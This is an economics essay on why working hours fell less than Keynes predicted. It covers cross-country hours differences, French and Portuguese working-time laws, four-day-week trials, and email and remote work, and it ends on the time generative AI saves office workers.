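Keynes's forecast required working hours to fall by about 0.55% for every 1% rise in productivity, nearly three times the long-run estimate. In the United States, the full-time week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to 39 in 2007 while productivity rose more than fivefold, which implies a fall of only about 0.1% for every 1% rise. Boppart and Krusell concluded that Keynes correctly predicted that hours would fall but greatly overestimated how much.

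Their estimate describes the historical trend but does not by itself establish its cause. Hours might have fallen because richer people wanted more free time, or because unions and governments shortened the working week. Boppart and Krusell argue that over a century institutions must respond to what people want. This is plausible for the whole trend, but the large drop after 1913 coincided with a political campaign for the eight-hour day, and wages had already been rising for decades by then.

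Another objection is that well-paid people often seem to work longer hours than badly paid people, whereas the model implies that they should work less. Boppart and Krusell reply that the evidence is mixed. They cite a study by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante that found a negative relationship between wages and hours, with estimates that imply an elasticity of 0.18. People on high wages may also be working more while a temporary opportunity lasts, or may dislike work less.

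### Why the working week stopped shrinking

If American pay had risen eightfold and Americans had cut their hours as the long-run estimate suggests, their work week would now be approaching 31 hours. In 2012 it was 38.5 hours. About a third of the gap between that and Keynes's 15 hours is therefore specific to the United States. The rest is because people in rich countries generally have taken more of their gains as income than he expected.

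Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard, argues in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) that the American working week stopped shrinking because most families never received the income growth that Keynes had in mind. The inflation-adjusted income of the median American family grew 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but only 0.3% a year from 1973 to 2012. Average hourly pay for workers below supervisory level, in 2013 dollars, rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, then slipped to $20.13 by 2013. The working week stopped shrinking at about the same time as pay stopped rising.

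The changes in working hours fit in size as well as timing. With an elasticity of 0.2, the rise in hourly pay up to 1973 should have shortened the week by about 10%. According to Huberman and Minns, it fell 8.5% between 1950 and 1970, from 42.4 hours to 38.8. The small fall in pay after 1973 should have lengthened the week by only about 1%.

Stagnant pay explains less well how leisure changed among people with different levels of education. Aguiar and Hurst found that Americans with and without college education had about equal leisure in 1965, and that those with less education gained more of it over the next four decades. Their wages lagged behind those of better-educated workers, so if the income effect dominated, they should have gained less. Some of their extra leisure may have been unwanted, because they could not find work or could find only badly paid jobs. The share of men who had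 a job or were looking for one fell from 78.8% in 1973 to 70.2% in 2012. Stagnant pay can still explain why people with jobs kept working the same hours.

Competition for status may explain more of Keynes's error. He recognised that relative needs might be insatiable but assumed they would not keep people at work. If everyone works more to buy a better house than the neighbours, everyone loses free time without gaining status. Huberman and Minns describe a model by Bowles and Park (2005) in which people try to match the spending of the rich, so hours are longer where incomes are more unequal. Huberman and Minns's own workplace records from 1870 to 1900 give the model some support, since wider pay gaps went with longer hours in the United States, Canada and Australia.

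But wide pay gaps could also lengthen hours without any desire for status. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman argue that people work longer when a promotion brings a larger rise in pay. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether hours depend mainly on pay gaps inside the firm or on the spending of rich neighbours. If people are trying to keep up with their neighbours, they should work longer when the neighbours spend more, even if their own prospects at work stay the same. The large gain in leisure among less educated Americans also counts against a simple version of the status theory, which predicts that those who fell behind would work more to catch up.

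New products give people reasons to keep earning even if they do not care about status. In 1930 the telephone was still a luxury, and fewer than half of American households had one. Later, almost everyone needed one to take part in ordinary life. Cars became a necessity in cities that grew up around them. Friedman calls these network effects, and he thinks they help explain why families with slowly growing incomes did not cut their hours. But new products were already arriving while the working week was shrinking. They could explain why it stopped shrinking only if they created new wants faster after 1970, and Friedman knows of no one who has shown this. Some new products also give people a reason to work less by making free time more enjoyable, as video games may have done for young men.

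Work has become more pleasant. In 1870 almost half of American workers were farmers or farm labourers, and fewer than 5% were professionals or managers. By the early twenty-first century about 1% worked on farms and more than a third were professionals or managers. In the 1985 survey, people rated paid work above cooking, cleaning, shopping and nearly every other household chore, though below watching television. Keynes expected people to want some work for its own sake, but he thought three hours a day would be enough.

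Better jobs could help explain why educated people gained less leisure, since they are more likely to have interesting work. But their wages also rose faster, so each hour off meant giving up more pay. Researchers could tell these motives apart by following people who inherit money and keep the same job. Their hourly pay does not change, so those who work mainly for the income should cut their hours, while those who enjoy the work should not. More pleasant work has the same weakness as new products in explaining the halt around 1970, because Americans had already been moving from farms and factories into offices for decades.

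Keynes also assumed that people would share the remaining work fairly evenly. Friedman contrasts this with the economist James Meade's suggestion in 1965 that automated industries might need only a small part of the workforce. Everyone else would then have to compete for low-paid jobs serving the owners of the machines. Technology could then reduce the demand for labour without shortening most people's working week, because those with low wages could not afford to work less.

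## National working-time choices and four-day-week trials

Rich countries can buy much the same machines and software, but their workers work very different hours. The table gives average annual hours per worker, including part-timers. *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), by the Japanese labour research institute JILPT, reproduces these figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

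| Country | 1985 | 2000 | 2024 | Change, 1985–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,880 | 1,796 | −5% |
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,821 | 1,617 | −23% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,526 | 1,512 | −6% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,542 | 1,491 | −10% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,465 | 1,331 | −20% |

The OECD compiles these figures to track each country over time. Countries measure hours differently, so the gaps between them are approximate. Still, the average American worked about 465 hours more than the average German in 2024, or more than eleven 40-hour weeks.

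The gap in working hours between the United States and continental Europe opened in the 1970s. Americans worked shorter hours than the French or the Germans before the First World War, and workers in all three countries had similar hours in the late 1960s (Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote, 2006, *Work and Leisure in the United States and Europe*).

*Why Do Americans Work so Much More than Europeans?* (Prescott, 2004) compares countries by hours worked per person aged 15 to 64 and by output per hour. In 1970–74 the French worked 5% more than Americans and produced 26% less per hour. By 1993–96 they worked 32% less and produced 10% more per hour. French output per person was about three-quarters of the American level in both periods. Relative to Americans, the French had converted almost all their extra productivity growth into fewer hours. The German figures are similar.

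Only some of those missing hours were time off that people had chosen. Alesina and colleagues divided the early-2000s gap with the United States into three parts.

| Share of the gap due to | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with jobs | 36% | 31% | 59% |
| Fewer weeks worked a year | 39% | 44% | 29% |
| A shorter normal week | 25% | 26% | 13% |

People without jobs include the unemployed as well as those who retired early or stayed at home by choice. Alesina and colleagues found little sign in time diaries that Europeans used their time away from paid work to cook and clean. The French spent 1.5 hours a week more than Americans on preparing food, but 2.4 hours less on child care and 0.9 hours less on housework. However, the French diaries recorded less leisure than the American ones, perhaps because France collected them only in February, when few people are on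 holiday. The size of the leisure gap is therefore uncertain.

Among 40 OECD economies, those with higher output per hour tend to have shorter working years, as Olson (2026) showed in *The countries that work the most hours produce the least per hour*. The United States is an exception, and economists disagree about why.

### Taxes

Prescott attributed almost all of the difference in hours worked between the United States and France or Germany to taxes. If a German worked more in the mid-1990s and produced another €100, income tax, social security contributions and sales taxes took about €60 of it. In the United States, the share was about 40%.

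He assumed that governments return nearly all of this revenue to households as benefits or as services that people value like their own spending. High taxes then leave people no poorer on average, but they make an hour off cheaper, because it costs less in lost take-home pay. The substitution effect reduces hours, with no income effect to offset it. The predicted share of usable time that people spend at work is

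h = (1 − α) / [(1 − α) + b × (C/Y) / (1 − τ)]

Here α is capital's share of income (0.32), b is the value people place on free time (1.54), C/Y is consumption as a share of output and τ is the tax rate on extra earnings. Prescott assumed that people have 100 usable hours a week. For Germany in 1993–96, with τ at 0.59 and C/Y at 0.74, the formula gives about 19.5 hours of work a week per person of working age. With the American tax rate of 0.40 and everything else unchanged, it gives about 26.

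| | Tax rate, 1970–74 | Actual hours | Predicted hours | Tax rate, 1993–96 | Actual hours | Predicted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 52% | 24.6 | 24.6 | 59% | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| France | 49% | 24.4 | 25.4 | 59% | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Italy | 41% | 19.2 | 28.3 | 64% | 16.5 | 18.8 |
| Japan | 25% | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37% | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| United States | 40% | 23.5 | 26.4 | 40% | 25.9 | 24.6 |

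Prescott chose b to make predicted hours match actual hours on average, so the differences between countries are a better test of the model than the overall level. The model's predictions are close for Germany but off by nine hours for Italy in the early 1970s. It also predicts that American hours would fall between the two periods, but they rose by 10%. Prescott noted that married women accounted for all of the rise and suggested that tax reforms in the 1980s had made it more worthwhile for a household to have a second earner.

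A more serious objection to the tax explanation is that people would have to respond to taxes very strongly. Alesina and colleagues calculated that hours would need to rise about 0.9% for every 1% increase in take-home pay. In studies of individual men, the response is rarely above 0.24%, even after removing the income effect. Women respond much more, by about 1%, so taxes could explain the gap for married women. Alesina and colleagues concluded that taxes explain at most half of the overall gap.

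The timing doesn't fit well either. European hours kept falling from the mid-1970s onwards, while nearly all the tax increases came before the late 1980s.

### Unions, regulation and shared time off

Alesina and colleagues argued that unions and labour regulation mattered more. Union agreements covered more than 80% of workers in France, Germany and Sweden, but fewer than 20% in the United States. After the 1973 oil crisis, European unions responded to rising unemployment by demanding shorter hours at the same total pay, under the slogan "work less—work all". French law required 25 days of paid leave a year, while American law required none. German law required 20 days, which union agreements raised to about 29.

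Legally required holidays account for 80% of the difference in weeks worked between the United States and Europe and 30% of the difference in total hours. These are accounting shares and may overstate the effect of the law, since employers might have granted some of those days anyway.

Taxes and union coverage tend to be high in the same countries, so a comparison at one date cannot separate their effects. Alesina and colleagues therefore followed up to 18 countries from 1960 to 1995. Before they accounted for unions, a tax rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 19 fewer hours a year per person of working age. When they included union membership, the figure fell to 7 hours, too small to distinguish from zero. Union membership ten percentage points higher was associated with 27 fewer hours.

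The test uses union membership to measure union power, which it does poorly. Only about 10% of French employees belonged to a union, while collective agreements covered about 95%. The result also doesn't show why unions wanted shorter hours. They may have been trying to protect their members' jobs, or workers may have wanted more leisure as their incomes rose (the income effect) and used unions to get it. Japan's working year has shortened even more than Germany's since 1985, so hours can also fall without powerful European unions.

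Alesina and colleagues also considered whether people enjoy time off more when their friends and relatives are off too. Most people take the same two days off each week, even though this crowds the roads on the other five. In American states whose laws weaken unions, even workers outside unions took about a day less holiday a year. If each person's time off makes other people want more, a small initial effect from taxes or unions could grow larger across the whole country.

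This could reconcile Prescott's results with the weak responses of individuals only if the total effect were about four times the direct one. In the simple model that Alesina and colleagues used, the total effect is at most twice the direct one. The wish to be off together also does not explain why hours began to diverge in the 1970s, since Americans presumably share it.

### Laws that shortened the working week

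France reduced its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982 and to 35 in 2000–02. Employees can still work longer, with the extra hours counted as overtime. Although the second cut shortened the standard week by 10%, average annual hours per French employee fell by less than 4% between 1995 and 2005, from 1,480 to 1,427.

Supporters of work-sharing hoped that shorter hours would create jobs. Raposo and van Ours (2008) summarise the French evidence in *How Working Time Reduction Affects Employment and Earnings*. Crépon and Kramarz found that the 1982 cut in working hours created no jobs and increased unemployment. Estevão and Sá found that the 35-hour week led more people to change jobs but did not affect total employment. The government reduced employers' social security contributions at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the shorter week on firms.

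Portugal's 1996 reform is a cleaner test. A new government unexpectedly cut the standard week from 44 hours to 40, in two steps. It did not subsidise employers, who could not reduce monthly pay, so hourly pay rose.

Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, compared firms where the law affected at least one worker with firms where it affected none. They also studied firms that had already shortened hours through collective agreements.

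| Change relative to comparison firms | Firms affected by the 1996 law | Firms with earlier agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per worker | −6% | Fell |
| Hourly pay | +6% | Rose |
| Employment | −2% | No decline |
| Sales | −4% | No decline |
| Sales per hour worked | +4.4% | Rose in line with hourly pay |

At the firms affected by the law, higher output per hour made up for much, but not all, of the lost time. Some of the improvement probably came from machinery, since productivity rose more in capital-intensive industries. But it also rose in labour-intensive industries, where people may have worked harder or been less tired.

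Raposo and van Ours followed individual workers and found that those whose hours fell kept roughly the same monthly earnings and were no more likely to lose their jobs. Employment still fell because firms hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more. Workers already on 40 hours or less were more likely to lose their jobs if many of their colleagues had worked longer hours before the law.

The size of the losses is less certain than the table suggests. In an earlier paper with the same title, Lopes and Tondini compared workers under different collective agreements and found only a small, statistically insignificant fall in employment. They also found that affected firms maintained or increased their sales, partly by raising prices, whereas the later study found no evidence of higher prices.

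### Four-day-week trials

In a typical four-day-week trial, employees keep their full pay and aim to do all their previous work in 80% of the time, which requires them to produce 25% more per hour. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, the plan for a new trial, distinguishes this arrangement from part-time work, which reduces pay, and from compressed hours, which fit the same working time into fewer days.

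The largest study was published in Nature Human Behaviour in July 2025. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries for six months, and compared them with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. According to the publisher's press release, Scimex's *4-day workweek makes workers happier and more confident at their jobs*, average working time fell by about five hours a week, well short of a full eight-hour day.

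Employees whose hours fell reported less burnout, greater job satisfaction and better health than those at the comparison companies. People whose week shortened by eight hours or more improved the most. Better sleep, less fatigue and a stronger sense that they could do their work explained part of the improvement. The gains remained 12 months after the trial began, which suggests that novelty was not the only cause.

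The evidence on output is much weaker. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* points out that the study did not analyse company-wide productivity. Fan noted that more than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week, which suggests that they weren't worried about profits. Before the trial, each company had spent about eight weeks reorganising its work and removing unnecessary meetings, which might have raised productivity even without the shorter week.

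The companies also volunteered. A firm is more likely to join if its managers already know that staff waste time or that a day off will help them recruit. The comparison group helps rule out explanations that would apply to all employees over those six months, but it cannot show what would happen at a firm that did not want to take part. Employees reported their own outcomes and may have exaggerated the benefits, hoping to keep the extra day off.

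Evidence from Portugal suggests how much results can depend on whether firms volunteer to shorten hours. Asai and colleagues found that the firms with earlier agreements were already more productive than those the law later affected, and they thought firms that could shorten hours cheaply had done so first. Sales fell by 4% at the firms that waited for the law, but someone who studied only the firms with earlier agreements would have concluded that shorter hours did not reduce sales or jobs.

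Other studies also found benefits for employees. In the review *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, work–life balance improved in all 11 studies that measured it, mental health in 9 of 11, and general health in 7 of 12. No study found a significant deterioration.

Some jobs are harder to fit into fewer hours. Cancelling meetings, for example, does not reduce the number of people waiting at a service desk. *Evaluation of a Reduced Work Schedule and Housing Authority Employee Wellbeing* compared public housing employees who chose shorter schedules with colleagues who did not. Participants reported less overload, but differences in stress were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Managers and staff who dealt with clients had trouble taking all their time off.

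### The coordination argument

Even if shorter hours make people happier, firms and workers may avoid them because anyone who cuts hours alone loses out. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) presents this as a game between competing firms. In a simple example, two firms share a market worth $200 a day, and new software makes both more productive. Each can use the gain to shorten its employees' hours or to produce more. The table gives the first firm's daily revenue.

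| | Rival shortens hours | Rival produces more |
|---|---|---|
| First firm shortens hours | $100 | $70 |
| First firm produces more | $130 | $100 |

Whatever the rival does, the first firm earns $30 more by expanding. The rival faces the same choice, so both expand. Each earns $100, the same as if both had shortened hours, and their employees gain no free time. Dasdan proved exactly when every firm in a simplified market will expand even though all firms and workers would be better off if none did.

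In the model, total spending in the market is fixed, so if both firms produce more, customers get more for the same money. Most customers are also workers, so across the economy some of the apparent waste is a rise in real pay. Long hours are a coordination failure only if people would have preferred more free time to that rise in pay.

The Portuguese results partly fit the argument, since affected firms lost sales relative to firms that did not have to change. Some of the lost business may have gone to those competitors, in which case the country lost less than 4%. The results for firms with earlier agreements are harder to interpret. Collective agreements in Portugal usually cover a sector or an area, so many of these firms may have shortened their hours at the same time as their rivals. That would have protected them from losing customers, as the coordination argument predicts. But they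 were also the firms best able to afford the change, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

The four-day-week trials are evidence against the claim that no firm can cut its hours unless its competitors do too. Most of the participating companies cut their hours without waiting for competitors and chose to continue, although these companies may be unusual.

In another version, workers may want more time off only if their friends and families get it too. Laws and union agreements could then make people better off by giving everyone the same holidays. Alesina and colleagues tested this by comparing life satisfaction across European countries, using holidays set by collective agreements to predict hours worked. People were somewhat more satisfied where hours were shorter, but the comparison covered only ten countries. Alesina and colleagues warned that the result fell far short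 of supporting any policy.

In Portugal, Asai and colleagues attributed the lost sales and jobs mainly to the sudden rise in hourly pay. Firms can avoid that cost if hours fall no faster than productivity rises. American productivity grew by 1.4% a year between 2005 and 2018. At that rate, a 6% cut in working hours with no change in weekly pay would take about four and a half years. Workers would give up pay rises during that time, but labour costs per unit of output would not increase.

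## Email, smartphones and the longer working day

Email and smartphones cut the time each message takes, yet many professionals who use them find that work spreads into their evenings. This can happen if people send many more messages or come to expect faster replies.

### How quicker messages can take more time

The time a person spends on messages is the number of messages multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose a manager spends two hours a day on 10 letters and phone calls, at 12 minutes each, and email cuts the time per message to 3 minutes. If she still handles 10 messages a day, she saves an hour and a half. If the number rises to 40, she saves nothing, and at 60 she spends three hours.

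The number can rise that far because a sender spends only part of the time that a message takes up. An email to ten colleagues might take two minutes to write and a minute for each of them to read, so the sender spends only two of the 12 minutes it uses. People who consider only their own time will therefore send some messages that are worth less than the time they take from everyone else.

The manager could make up for the extra hour she spends on messages by dropping other tasks. If she still has to finish them, a phone lets her take the hour from her evening. Once some people reply in the evening, their colleagues may begin to expect it of others. Anyone who doesn't reply then risks looking uncommitted, even if no manager has asked for evening work. As in the coordination argument about firms, everyone might prefer quiet evenings, but each person loses by being the only one offline.

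### The BlackBerry studies

Melissa Mazmanian, Wanda Orlikowski and JoAnne Yates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this process among users of the BlackBerry, the leading device for wireless email before the iPhone. *CrackBerries* reports early findings from their 69 interviews with all 27 employees of a small venture capital firm, 22 people at a law firm with 270 lawyers, 12 other finance professionals and 8 spouses.

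The users said the BlackBerry relieved stress because they could follow events at work from a distance and catch problems early. They did not think of it as an electronic leash. But they expected other people to read their messages within hours, and felt growing pressure to be available themselves. They saw this pressure as unrelated to their own use of the device. Their spouses were less enthusiastic, and saw little value in having someone at home whose attention was on a screen.

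*The Autonomy Paradox* (2013), their later and fuller study, explains how individual choices produced the pressure. According to Bader and Kaiser, in *Autonomy and Control?*, the study drew on repeated interviews with 48 professionals from several organisations. At first these people checked their email regularly because it suited them. Then they began to answer faster, the volume of email grew, they felt more obliged to the people they wrote to, and the delay they considered acceptable shrank. They had gained control over when and where they worked, but their combined habits made it harder for any of them to stop working.

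In the interview *MIT's JoAnne Yates on information overload*, Yates said that teams rarely discuss how quickly they expect replies, which allows a "spiral of expectations" to develop. She recommended that they state their expectations openly and decide whether to change them.

The same device did not have this effect everywhere. Mazmanian also followed in-house lawyers and travelling sales staff at a footwear and apparel company. Acciona's *Constant digital hyperconnectivity* describes how, within a couple of years, the lawyers went from being delighted with the BlackBerry to being uneasy about it, while the sales staff, who had been reluctant, came to like it. The lawyers served their colleagues mainly by email, so being a good lawyer came to mean checking it constantly. The sales staff used the device in such different ways that no shared expectation formed, and they could answer messages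 on the road when it saved them time at a computer later.

The contrast suggests that shared expectations matter more than the device. But the evidence comes from interviews with small groups of professionals, many in law and finance, where long hours were common before wireless email. The interviews explain how pressure to be available can build up, but they cannot establish how many hours it added to anyone's week.

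### Longer hours and longer days

Email can increase the total hours people work, make them work harder in each hour, or break up their time with interruptions and evening tasks, and it can cause any of these changes without the others. People who complain that work has taken over their lives may mean any of the three. A claims handler who adds an hour after dinner works longer hours. If she processes 12 claims in the time she used to spend on 10, she is working harder in each hour. If she works the same hours but answers a message every few minutes, her time is more broken up.

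Email and calendar records are clearer evidence of a fragmented working day than of a longer one. Microsoft (2020) found that its own staff spent an average of four more hours a week collaborating after they went fully remote that spring, and that weekly meeting time rose by 10%. One employee described working from 9:30 to 1:30 and again from 3:30 to 7:30, with exercise and chores in between. That day lasts ten hours but contains only eight hours of work. Microsoft sells email, calendar and meeting software, so it has a commercial interest in how people interpret such figures.

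DeFilippis, Polzer and colleagues studied email and meeting records from the 2020 lockdowns. The time between a person's first and last email or meeting of the day grew by about 48 minutes. People attended more meetings, and the meetings had more participants but were shorter. The Daily Herald reported that total meeting time fell by 11.5%, or nearly 20 minutes a day. The number of emails eventually returned to its earlier level. The working day stayed longer in some cities, including New York, but not in others.

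Polzer cautioned that a longer span does not necessarily mean more hours of work, but other researchers have cited the 0.8 hours as additional working time. The records support only the conclusion that people spread their work over more of the day and attended more meetings.

*Work from Home and Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2023) used a better measure of working time. It covered more than 10,000 employees of HCL Technologies, a large Indian IT services company, from April 2019 to August 2020. The company moved everyone from the office to their homes in March 2020. Software on employees' computers recorded the time they spent actively using work-related programs and added any meetings in their calendars. Someone who sat at a desk for eight hours might register only five hours of work.

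Average recorded working time rose from 5.1 to 7.0 hours a day, while output stayed almost the same. Work outside normal business hours increased by 18%. Comparing employees with their own earlier records, Gibbs and colleagues estimated that output per hour fell by 8–19%. The unadjusted averages imply a fall of about 28%.

Employees spent more time in meetings, which became larger, shorter and more frequent, and had less time to work without interruption. They also had fewer one-to-one meetings with their managers. These changes were associated with lower productivity. The HCL data are evidence that working hours became both longer and more fragmented.

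The way HCL measured output helps explain why its employees worked longer. Each employee had a monthly goal, such as a number of finished pieces of code, and at least half of all monthly scores were exactly 100% of the goal. HCL did not lower the goals when staff began working from home. If coordinating with colleagues took more time, employees had to work longer to meet them.

The pandemic itself is a less likely cause. Hours and productivity did not change until employees began working from home, and they did not follow the later rise and fall of infections. Productivity fell more among parents with children at home, but it also fell among employees without children. A more serious concern is that the software may have missed work in the office. It counted scheduled meetings but not spontaneous conversations at someone's desk. When such conversations moved online, the software could count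 them, which would make the increase in hours look too large.

Remote work has raised productivity in some other jobs. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2015 that both hours and productivity rose when Chinese call-centre staff worked from home. Examiners at the US patent office became 4.4% more productive when they could work from anywhere. Neither job requires much coordination with colleagues, which supports the view that meetings and messages caused much of the loss at HCL.

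### How hard people work in each hour

Researchers usually measure work intensity by asking people about it. In *Working still harder*, Green, Felstead and colleagues (2022) built an index from a British survey that asks people whether their job requires very hard work, how often they work at very high speed, and how often they work to tight deadlines. The average rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation between 2001 and 2017, with increases in most industries and nearly all occupations.

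To find out whether computers contributed, they grouped workers by occupation and industry and checked whether intensity rose more in groups whose use of computers became more complex. On a four-level scale of complexity, a rise of one level went with an increase in intensity of 0.17 standard deviations. The average worker moved up 0.4 of a level, which corresponds to about 0.07 standard deviations (0.4 × 0.17), or roughly a third of the total increase. Teamwork, repetitive tasks, self-employment and the need to keep learning accounted for about another fifth, leaving around half unexplained.

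Green and colleagues suggest that computers intensify work by removing gaps between tasks and making it easier to do several things at once, and by helping managers monitor effort. The survey cannot separate these two effects or isolate those of email or phones. The direct evidence on phones is mixed. In a 2009 study of Australian workers, Bittman, Brown and Wajcman found that mobile phones intensified men's work but not women's.

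Most of the additional effort was not voluntary. In *Work Intensity in Britain*, Green, Felstead and colleagues reported that the effort jobs required kept rising between 2012 and 2017, while fewer private-sector workers said they put in a lot more than their job demanded. The BlackBerry users, by contrast, described first taking on extra work by choice.

Green, Davies and colleagues report in *Is the Job Quality Gender Gap Narrowing?* that work intensity in Britain fell after 2017 and by 2024 had returned to its 2006 level. In 1992, 21% of men spent three-quarters or more of their working time at high speed. That share had reached 44% by 2017 but was down to 37% in 2024. British workplaces kept using computers over those seven years, so more computing does not always mean harder work. Green and colleagues had argued in 2022 that employers could use technology to intensify work because employees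 had lost bargaining power. On that view, intensity can fall while technology advances, but they had no direct measure of bargaining power to test it.

The 2024 results in *Trends in job quality*, by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, show that work in the EU became slightly more intense over the last three rounds of the agency's survey. Conditions worsened for women and improved for men, so the results do not suggest that connected devices made everyone's work more intense.

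### Unrecorded work and measured productivity

Work that employers and statisticians do not record makes labour productivity look higher than it is. Bader and Kaiser describe Claire, a marketing professional whom the researcher Melissa Gregg interviewed about working at home. Claire worked three days a week and often caught up on work after putting her son to bed.

Suppose an employee is paid for 24 hours a week, works another 4 unpaid in the evenings and produces $1,200 worth of output. If statisticians count only the paid hours, they will put her productivity at $50 an hour, but it is actually about $43 over the full 28 hours.

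A constant amount of evening work would make the level of productivity too high in every year without affecting its growth. The error in growth depends on how unrecorded work changes:

measured growth = true growth + growth of (actual hours ÷ recorded hours)

If people with a recorded 40-hour week went from doing no unrecorded work to doing 48 minutes of it a week over ten years, their actual hours would rise by 2% relative to their recorded hours. Official figures would then overstate productivity growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. With an error of that size, true American productivity growth between 2005 and 2018 would be about 1.2% a year instead of 1.4%. Growing evening work would therefore make the slowdown slightly worse than it appears.

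How much evening work the statistics miss depends on how statisticians count hours. Payroll records usually show paid hours, while a household survey can include evening work if people remember to report it. At HCL, for example, a statistician who assumed that every employee worked an eight-hour day throughout would have estimated that productivity fell by about 0.5%, in line with output, instead of by 8–19%.

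Recorded hours can also include time when people are not working. The HCL software registered only about five hours of work a day while employees were in the office. Employees probably spent some of the remaining time talking about work, but they spent some of it on breaks and personal browsing. If phones lead people to do more personal business during paid hours, official figures will understate output per hour of actual work. Connected devices could therefore either raise or lower measured productivity.

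### Flexibility and the trend in hours

Eurofound's surveys show that working long weeks and using free time for work have become less common, which suggests that connected devices have not lengthened work for most people.

| Share of EU workers | Earlier survey | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use free time to deal with work demands | 31% (2010) | 20% |
| Work 48 hours or more a week | 20% (2005) | 11% |
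| Find it difficult to take an hour or two off | 37% (2010) | 31% |
| Can adapt their hours within limits (employees only) | 16% (2010) | 22% |

In Britain, the share of men working more than 48 hours a week fell from 22% in 2006 to 14% in 2024. Average annual hours per worker also fell between 2000 and 2024 in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Smartphones went from a novelty to nearly universal over much the same period.

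These averages are consistent with the BlackBerry studies, because lawyers and investors are a small part of the workforce and their hours may have grown while other people's shrank. People may also fail to count a few minutes of email at home as work, but they would have to leave out a lot of email for the fall from 31% to 20% to have been an increase.

Working at home can also increase both work and free time by removing the commute. In an American survey by Barrero and colleagues, people who no longer commuted said they spent about 35% of the time saved on their jobs. At that rate, someone who had commuted for an hour a day would work 21 minutes more and have 39 minutes left for other things. At HCL, however, employees with longer commutes did not increase their hours more than others, so saved travel time does not explain the longer days there.

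Many workers value control over their hours, even if they use it to work in the evening. Claire was grateful to be able to choose when to catch up, and found it relaxing to sit on the couch with her husband while they both worked on their laptops. But seeing a laptop at home also reminded her of work she could be doing. Surveys of remote workers are similarly mixed. Barrero and colleagues found that people valued shorter commutes and flexible hours, but Bellmann and Hübler found that remote work raised job satisfaction only temporarily and had no lasting effect on work–life balance.

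British workers have gained some control over when they work in recent years, but they have much less say over the work itself than in the early 1990s. Between 2017 and 2024, the share of British men who could decide when to start and finish rose from 48% to 54%, and the share of women from 41% to 45%. The share of employees with a lot of say over their tasks, methods and effort fell from 62% in 1992 to 34% in 2024, according to WISERD's *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table*.

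### Rules about contact outside working hours

If pressure to reply comes from shared expectations, a shared rule should work better than individual resolve, because nobody falls behind by following it. People may still break the rule, though. MIT News' *MIT Sloan study asks* describes partners at a firm who discussed their growing use of BlackBerrys at an annual retreat and agreed on guidelines, but still could not stop using the devices during the firm's meetings.

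Some governments have made disconnecting a legal right. Since 2017, French companies with at least 50 employees have had to negotiate over how staff can disconnect from work, or write a policy if talks fail. In August 2024, Australia gave employees of larger businesses the right to ignore contact outside working hours unless refusing is unreasonable, and it extended the right to small businesses a year later. Neither law forbids evening work, so someone who likes to catch up after her children are asleep can still do so.

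An employee who has a right to ignore messages may still answer them if promotion depends on seeming available. The French approach depends heavily on the agreement or policy each company adopts, while the Australian one needs employees who are willing to refuse. Either could help more by changing what managers expect than by settling individual disputes.

The fall in free-time work across the EU is weak evidence that such laws succeed. The figures cover countries with and without them, and compare 2010 with 2024, so some of the decline may have come before the French law took effect. Researchers could learn more by following employees of French companies just above and just below the 50-employee threshold, although several other French labour rules also begin to apply at that size and could affect the comparison.

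## What happens to the hours that generative AI saves

Email made each message quicker to send, but people sent more of them. Generative AI speeds up a much wider range of office work, including writing, programming and data analysis. Several surveys have measured how much time it saves, but researchers know less about what people do with that time.

### Five uses of saved time

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and writes eight reports at five hours each. An AI system cuts the time to four hours a report, which frees eight hours a week. The table shows five ways she could use those hours.

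| | Reports | Recorded hours | Reports per recorded hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Writes more reports | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Goes home earlier | 8 | 32 | 0.25 |
| Does other tasks | 8 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Checks the AI's work | 8 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Takes more breaks at work | 8 | 40 | 0.20 |

When AI helps an employee write reports faster, her measured productivity rises if she uses the saved time to write more reports or go home earlier. If she does other tasks, it rises only if statisticians count what she produces in them. If she spends the time checking the AI's drafts, she gains nothing overall, although she might still say in a survey that AI made her writing faster. Extra breaks, which economists call on-the-job leisure, make her better off without changing the statistics.

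Her week follows a simple identity:

hours at work = (number of tasks × time per task) + checking + slack

AI reduces the time per task. Total hours fall only if the other terms do not rise to fill the gap.

### How much time users save

The table compares three surveys of people who use AI at work.

| Survey | Date | Time saved by users | Time saved across the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 11 occupations | Late 2024 | 2.8% (average) | Not estimated |
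| South Korea | Mid-2025 | 3.8% (average) | 1.4% |
| Euro area, 11 countries | 2026 | 7.7% (median) | 3.8% |

The Danish figure comes from Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They and the national statistics office surveyed about 25,000 people in occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as marketing, teaching and software development. Users reported saving an average of 25 minutes on each day they used a chatbot, but they typically used one only every third or fourth day. Together, these answers imply that users saved 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour a week. The saving ranged from 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbots to 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not.

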